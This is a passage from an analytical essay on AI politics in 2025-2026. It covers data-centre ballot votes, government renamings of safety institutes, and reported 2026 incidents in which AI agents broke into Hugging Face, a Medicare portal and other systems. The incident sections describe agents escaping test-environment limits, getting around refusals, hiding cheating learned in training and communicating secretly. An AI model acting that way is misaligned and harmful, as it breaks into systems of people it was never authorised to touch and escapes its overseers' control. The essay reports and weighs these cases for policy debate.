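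California has passed laws on both concerns, although someone who looked only at two decisions from 2025 might have concluded that catastrophic risk had displaced workers' rights. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the law on the most advanced models. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire workers, objecting that it was too broad. In September 2026 the state adopted further laws on frontier AI and banned firing decisions made by AI alone.

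The same politicians often support both kinds of measure. Micah Lasher, who ran in the New York congressional primary that Alex Bores lost, co-sponsored the state's law on advanced AI and supports a halt to building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Sanders also wants a national ban on new data centres. He has criticised technology companies over jobs and wages for years, so the fear of extinction seems to have given him another reason to restrict them.

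A warning about one kind of AI risk may also lead legislators to ask for rules on every kind. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes Democrats demanding new regulation in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But demanding rules is easy, and legislators have limited time to debate and pass them. Counting hearings and votes on discrimination before and after such warnings would be a fairer test of whether the two concerns compete.

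### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures and reports that voters chose new limits in 40 of them, though other trackers give slightly different totals. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

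Many of the measures were milder than the headlines suggested. Some banned data centres, but others delayed approvals for 180 days or applied only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts of electricity. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, so the result is a weaker guide to the rest of the country.

People's reasons were mostly local. In Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said residents brought up electricity bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. The article describes the campaign as part of an older struggle over who has to live beside polluting industries. Much of the opposition began in Memphis, where Black-led groups objected to pollution from Elon Musk's xAI.

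The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* gives two reasons to doubt that limits on building data centres will do much for people who fear extinction, even though companies use data centres to train more capable models. Companies can build in another state or abroad, and engineers can make models more capable without more computing power by improving their methods. AI could become dangerous before a shortage of data centres slowed it down, so the Center for AI Safety thinks that preventing a catastrophe may require rules on the development of AI itself.

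The record so far supports its first point. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some small enough to avoid the new limits. A national ban would be harder to avoid, but companies could still build abroad.

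A limit on data centres can help the people who voted for it even if it does nothing to prevent extinction. If a proposed data centre moves from Ohio to another state, a family in Ohio keeps its quiet street, but the danger from a superintelligent system stays the same. Many rules on frontier models could reduce that danger but would do nothing about noise or electricity bills. Because the remedies differ, a campaign against data centres could use up political effort that might have gone into regulating AI development.

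So far there is little sign that the two concerns compete. According to ynet, citing Politico, campaigners worried about extinction did well by talking about jobs, children's safety and data centres instead of extinction. No Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign. Some winning candidates, such as Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator for Michigan, oppose data centres and also favour a pause in AI development.

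It is harder to say how much voters cared about AI in general. In one poll, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but more people said the same of corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran and immigration. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) also cautions against treating local land decisions as evidence of how the whole country views AI.

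### Growth and national rivalry

Governments want the economic growth they hope AI will bring, and they do not want another country to achieve it first. Both concerns might be losing to these goals. If that explains governments' decisions better than the idea that one concern distracts from the other, rules on biased software and rules on superintelligence should tend to fail together.

In 2025 the technology industry and its allies supported a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which would have blocked both California's rules on advanced models and Colorado's on discrimination. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) recounts that in December Trump issued an executive order threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws his administration considered "onerous".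 According to ynet, the attempted ban brought together consumer groups, opponents of monopolies, and AI engineers who fear the technology they helped build. Having a shared opponent seems to have done more to make people with the two concerns cooperate than years of appeals from researchers.

In March 2025 the US standards agency also removed references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers, and asked them to put more emphasis on economic competitiveness. The same revision removed both safety and ethics terms, so the distraction claim isn't needed to explain why either was dropped. That June the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

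Britain has balanced the two concerns less evenly. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on "bias or freedom of speech". In October Adam Beaumont, formerly head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became the institute's interim director, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

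The institute continued to study loss of control, which its staff could present as a matter of national security, while bias was explicitly left out. This is some of the best evidence that the two concerns compete within a single institution. But the institute's new work on crime included fraud and sexual images of children, which are present harms, so the government was choosing between security and social justice more than between the future and the present. The government announced the change alongside an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services, and said the change would support its plan for economic growth.

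The agendas of international summits changed in a similar way. At Bletchley in 2023, three of the four discussions about risk concerned dangers related to extinction or catastrophe, and the other concerned democracy, human rights and fairness. At its AI Action Summit in February 2025, the French government gave much more of the agenda to work, culture, innovation and AI in the public interest. Extinction became less prominent as some present concerns became more prominent, as one would expect if the two were competing for space.

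However, investment gained the most from the Paris summit. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Three days after Vance's speech, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The timing suggests American influence but does not prove it, because the government had already published its AI growth plan in January.

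India renamed the summit again for the Delhi meeting in February 2026, calling it the AI Impact Summit, and organised it around "people, planet and progress". One of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, and others dealt with skills, social inclusion, science and economic development. India's government had good reason to care about access to computing power, which is concentrated in a few rich countries. But a farmer who gets a useful chatbot may still need a way to appeal when a program refuses him a loan, and the agenda focused more on spreading the benefits of AI than on protections like that.

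## Whether the software agents of 2026 have closed the gap

Governments and donors can usually treat a biased scoring program and a future superintelligence as separate problems. Software agents are harder to classify. They are already on sale and have harmed identifiable people and organisations. They also sometimes do things nobody told them to, and people who fear losing control of AI expect this behaviour to become much more dangerous as AI becomes more capable.

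In early 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a written attack on a real person. Its anonymous operator had set it up to contribute to scientific software. According to a post on a personal blog, *The Accountability Gap* (Jonas, 2026), the operator denied telling it to attack anyone and had not read the piece before it appeared. Nobody can check the denial because the operator is anonymous. If it is true, an ethics researcher could ask what the operator owes the victim, and a safety researcher could ask why the agent did it.

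### The break-ins of 2026

The most serious incident that OpenAI has identified is its agents' attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents were responsible. The agents' test environment did not allow them to use the internet, but PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that they found a way online and concluded Hugging Face would have the solution to their test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a slightly different account in August, saying it thought the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

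Other victims learned much later that an agent had targeted them. OpenAI's models broke into RubyGems, an online coding service, earlier in the year, but this became public only in September, according to Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026). The research lab Transluce found that OpenAI's models had tried in May to get into Data USA, a site that collects public data on jobs and education, and a digital library at the University of New Mexico. By 6 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

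Other companies have had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. A Google Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* on the Ukrainian-language site bzh.life. Brangham and Norris also include Meta among the companies with such problems in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*.

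The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has documented OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. PBS also describes an agent that invented identities to try to trick people into installing malicious code.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

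On 18 June (19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. As part of an evaluation, OpenAI had given it an ordinary office task, researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then tried the Medicare portal, was refused there too, and found a way around the refusals.

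The direct harm was small. OpenAI's review found that the agent had read aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, but no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". He also described the agent's contact with other government sites as entirely normal, which is hard to reconcile with the failed attempt described in the later timeline.

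| Date in Australia | Days since the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails an address that the public uses to report security problems |
| 11 September | 84 | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notice the email |
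| 15 September | 88 | They confirm the weakness, inform the national cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | 97 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and about four more weeks to report it. Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Altman either did not know what his security team had recorded about three weeks before they met, or knew and did not formally report it.

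The government was slow too. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, and the prime minister's office first heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email. Ministerial staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first. The agency's head of information security said he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, represented the company at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

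### Who was responsible

OpenAI set the task and had the best chance of stopping the agent. It used an internal model without the usual safeguards in its public products, and nobody noticed what the model was doing. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, called the company's security "woeful" in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). He said preventing such hacks could be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would not have worked here, because the agent's task was to do research online.

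Closer monitoring might have worked. OpenAI has since started monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they misuse the internet. Kwon told the hearing that this had allowed the company to report a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Services Australia is partly to blame for keeping an old portal with a weakness that a criminal could also have found, but that does not excuse OpenAI.

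A responsibility gap in Matthias's sense exists only if nobody had enough control over the agent to deserve blame. OpenAI's engineers probably could not have predicted that it would break into this particular website, but they could have predicted that a model trained to overcome obstacles would sometimes overcome ones it should have left alone. Dana McKay, a computing researcher at RMIT University, calls the word "misaligned" "a bit disingenuous" for this reason. So the case looks mostly like a failure to assign known responsibility, as the Uber crash in Tempe was. How much OpenAI should have known in June depends partly on when it learned of the attempts its models had made in May.

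The gap is wider in criminal law. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that one relevant offence is unauthorised access to restricted data. Because an agent is not a legal person and cannot have intent or knowledge, a prosecutor would have to show that the company had them, which is very difficult if nobody there directed or foresaw what the agent did. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* similarly says that no one can yet say who is liable for the actions of agents in general.

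No Australian court has considered the question. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law, but ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says this is unclear.

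On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models cause harm that they did not take reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors could then focus on what the company failed to do, without having to prove that anyone intended a break-in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

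The Australian government also plans a regulator that can penalise AI companies, but does not expect to introduce the legislation until 2027. It has published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that for now they can choose whether to tell their agents' victims, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*.

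Some critics argue that talk of dangerous machines takes the blame away from the companies that build them. The Australian government described "a rogue AI agent" in its press release on the Medicare breach, but ministers still blamed OpenAI for the slow disclosure and proposed new legal duties for AI companies. OpenAI has so far faced no penalty for the breach.

### Early signs of loss of control

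People who fear advanced AI can point to the break-ins as small-scale examples of what they expect. ControlAI, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, announced that an agent "went rogue and hacked the Australian government". Kahn and Forlini (2026) interpret the Hugging Face attack similarly in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. The Medicare agent did not stop when the portal refused its requests, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated secretly and covered up their cheating. Several companies had such incidents within a few months, so one careless team cannot explain them all.

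None of these incidents was a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because people still had a clear way to regain control. OpenAI contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face and found no evidence that the Medicare agent had kept access to the portal. But the incidents do show that an agent can act against its makers' wishes for some time before anyone notices, nearly two months in the Medicare case. That delay would be far too long if a more capable system were doing something worse.

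### Ordinary negligence

Others see poor security that companies and journalists have presented as a machine rebellion. Loris Degioanni, founder of the cybersecurity company Sysdig, told Live Science that people always give an agent its task, tools and access, and that much of what looks like autonomy is the agent filling gaps in its instructions. The blogger outsideshot, in *Capability is not culpability*, complains that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave its model, so readers cannot tell whether the model was astonishingly capable or the request was badly written. In the Hugging Face case, at least, poor wording is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the agents were reportedly told explicitly not to use the web.

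A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal explains the same attack without assuming that the agents wanted anything for themselves. Some agents had cheated undetected during training and been rewarded for it, which reinforced both the cheating and the concealment. OpenAI then put the agents in a poorly secured test environment, gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

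The essay explains OpenAI's carelessness well, but its explanation is also close to what many safety researchers fear, which is that training will reward behaviour nobody intended and the people in charge will not see it. Someone who accepts the explanation could consistently believe both that better security would have prevented the attack and that the same kind of training would be very dangerous in a more capable system.

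The essay's two writers have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, and they say they have no special expertise in AI. They argue that "software need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage", because governments and criminals can deliberately use it to cause harm. On this view, what the Hugging Face agents were able to do matters more than whether they acted on their own. A criminal gang might want the same abilities and would have no reason to disclose the results.

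Some evidence supports this concern. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, warned in October that state-backed and other hackers were using AI to find weaknesses faster and attack on a larger scale, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). The agency had issued more than 4,400 warnings the previous year, an increase of 80 per cent, though that figure does not show how many cases involved AI. Burke said that the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours.

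The Breakthrough Journal essay is less convincing when it calls the idea of misalignment incoherent. It objects that people call a model misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a biological weapon and when it breaks its instructions to solve a problem. But people want good judgment in both cases, just as they want a locksmith who refuses to help burglars and doesn't break into houses himself. The objection does show that "misaligned" covers two different failures, and that a more obedient model would fix only one of them.

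The essay also claims that every high-profile incident involved models in training, in settings designed to test their limits, and compares these tests to flying a prototype aircraft to extremes. But one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack was already available to the public, and the Medicare agent was looking up spending figures. Aircraft manufacturers are also expected to test prototypes away from homes. The essay has better support for its claim that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards.

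The essay shares the AI ethics critics' complaint about distraction, but argues that the neglected subject is deliberate misuse, including catastrophes that fall short of extinction. It criticises a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, and the essay argues that preventing that should be enough of a goal. It does not measure how much attention misuse has lost.

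### One set of rules for both

One can also read the break-ins as proof that the same rules must cover both present harms and loss of control. *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026), by a former member of OpenAI's board, describes the attack as exposing a huge blind spot in AI policy. A law that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the Medicare agent, because OpenAI was using it internally.

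The duties Australia is considering would apply earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, companies would have to keep security controls in place at every stage of development, manage serious risks, publish their safety plans, allow independent evaluation, notify the government rapidly of incidents, and respond as standards change. Rapid notice would help both the owner of a hacked website and anyone looking for early signs that people were losing control of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which burdens them less than a limit on what they can build.

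The incidents are good evidence, but not proof, that one reporting rule can serve both concerns. They do not show that every rule should. Australia's planned standards would apply to companies that make the most advanced models, so they would do little about an anonymous person who runs an agent like MJ Rathbun, or about a foreign intelligence service. Those cases may need ordinary laws on defamation and hacking, and better-protected websites.

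### Evidence that would help to decide

The most useful evidence would come from running the same agents under better conditions, with clear instructions, normal safeguards and secure test environments. If the break-ins stopped, negligence would be the better explanation. If the agents kept looking for ways around their limits, and more capable models did so more often or hid it better, the fear of losing control would be more convincing. Researchers would need to measure how many attempts each model makes per run. The number of victims alone is not enough, because a company that runs more agents or searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents.

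OpenAI probably has much of the necessary data. It is reviewing tests back to November 2025 and says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to go through about 50 petabytes of records with help from its AI models. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. But both companies are checking their own conduct, and a model that reviews other models may miss the behaviour it was trained to miss. Transluce found attempts that had not been made public, which is a good reason to give outsiders access to the records.

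Publishing the agents' instructions would also help. If OpenAI had told the Medicare agent to get the figures by any means, its staff would deserve more of the blame and the agent's behaviour would be less surprising. If OpenAI had told it to respect every refusal, the behaviour would be more worrying. Whether one set of rules is enough is a separate question, which depends on whether the same inspectors and reports can deal with harms unrelated to break-ins.

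### What the incidents do not cover

None of these incidents came close to causing extinction, and nobody can calculate the probability of a takeover from the number of websites agents have entered. Kwon himself called the breach of the old statistics portal "not super-sophisticated", and it does not show that an agent could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

They also have very little bearing on most present harms. A biased hiring program may be following its instructions exactly, inside a secure system, so real-time alarms for unusual internet use would not detect it. The alarms would also miss surveillance that works as its owner intended, or a firm that replaces its clerks with agents that never break a rule.

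Australian politicians also considered these other subjects while dealing with OpenAI. The inquiry that questioned Kwon heard from unions and from musicians who object to AI companies using their work without payment, and the Greens senator Mehreen Faruqi responded to the hack by calling for a moratorium on data centres. But the new regulator is for the makers of frontier AI, so it would probably not have covered the Australian government's own Robodebt scheme, which needed only simple arithmetic.
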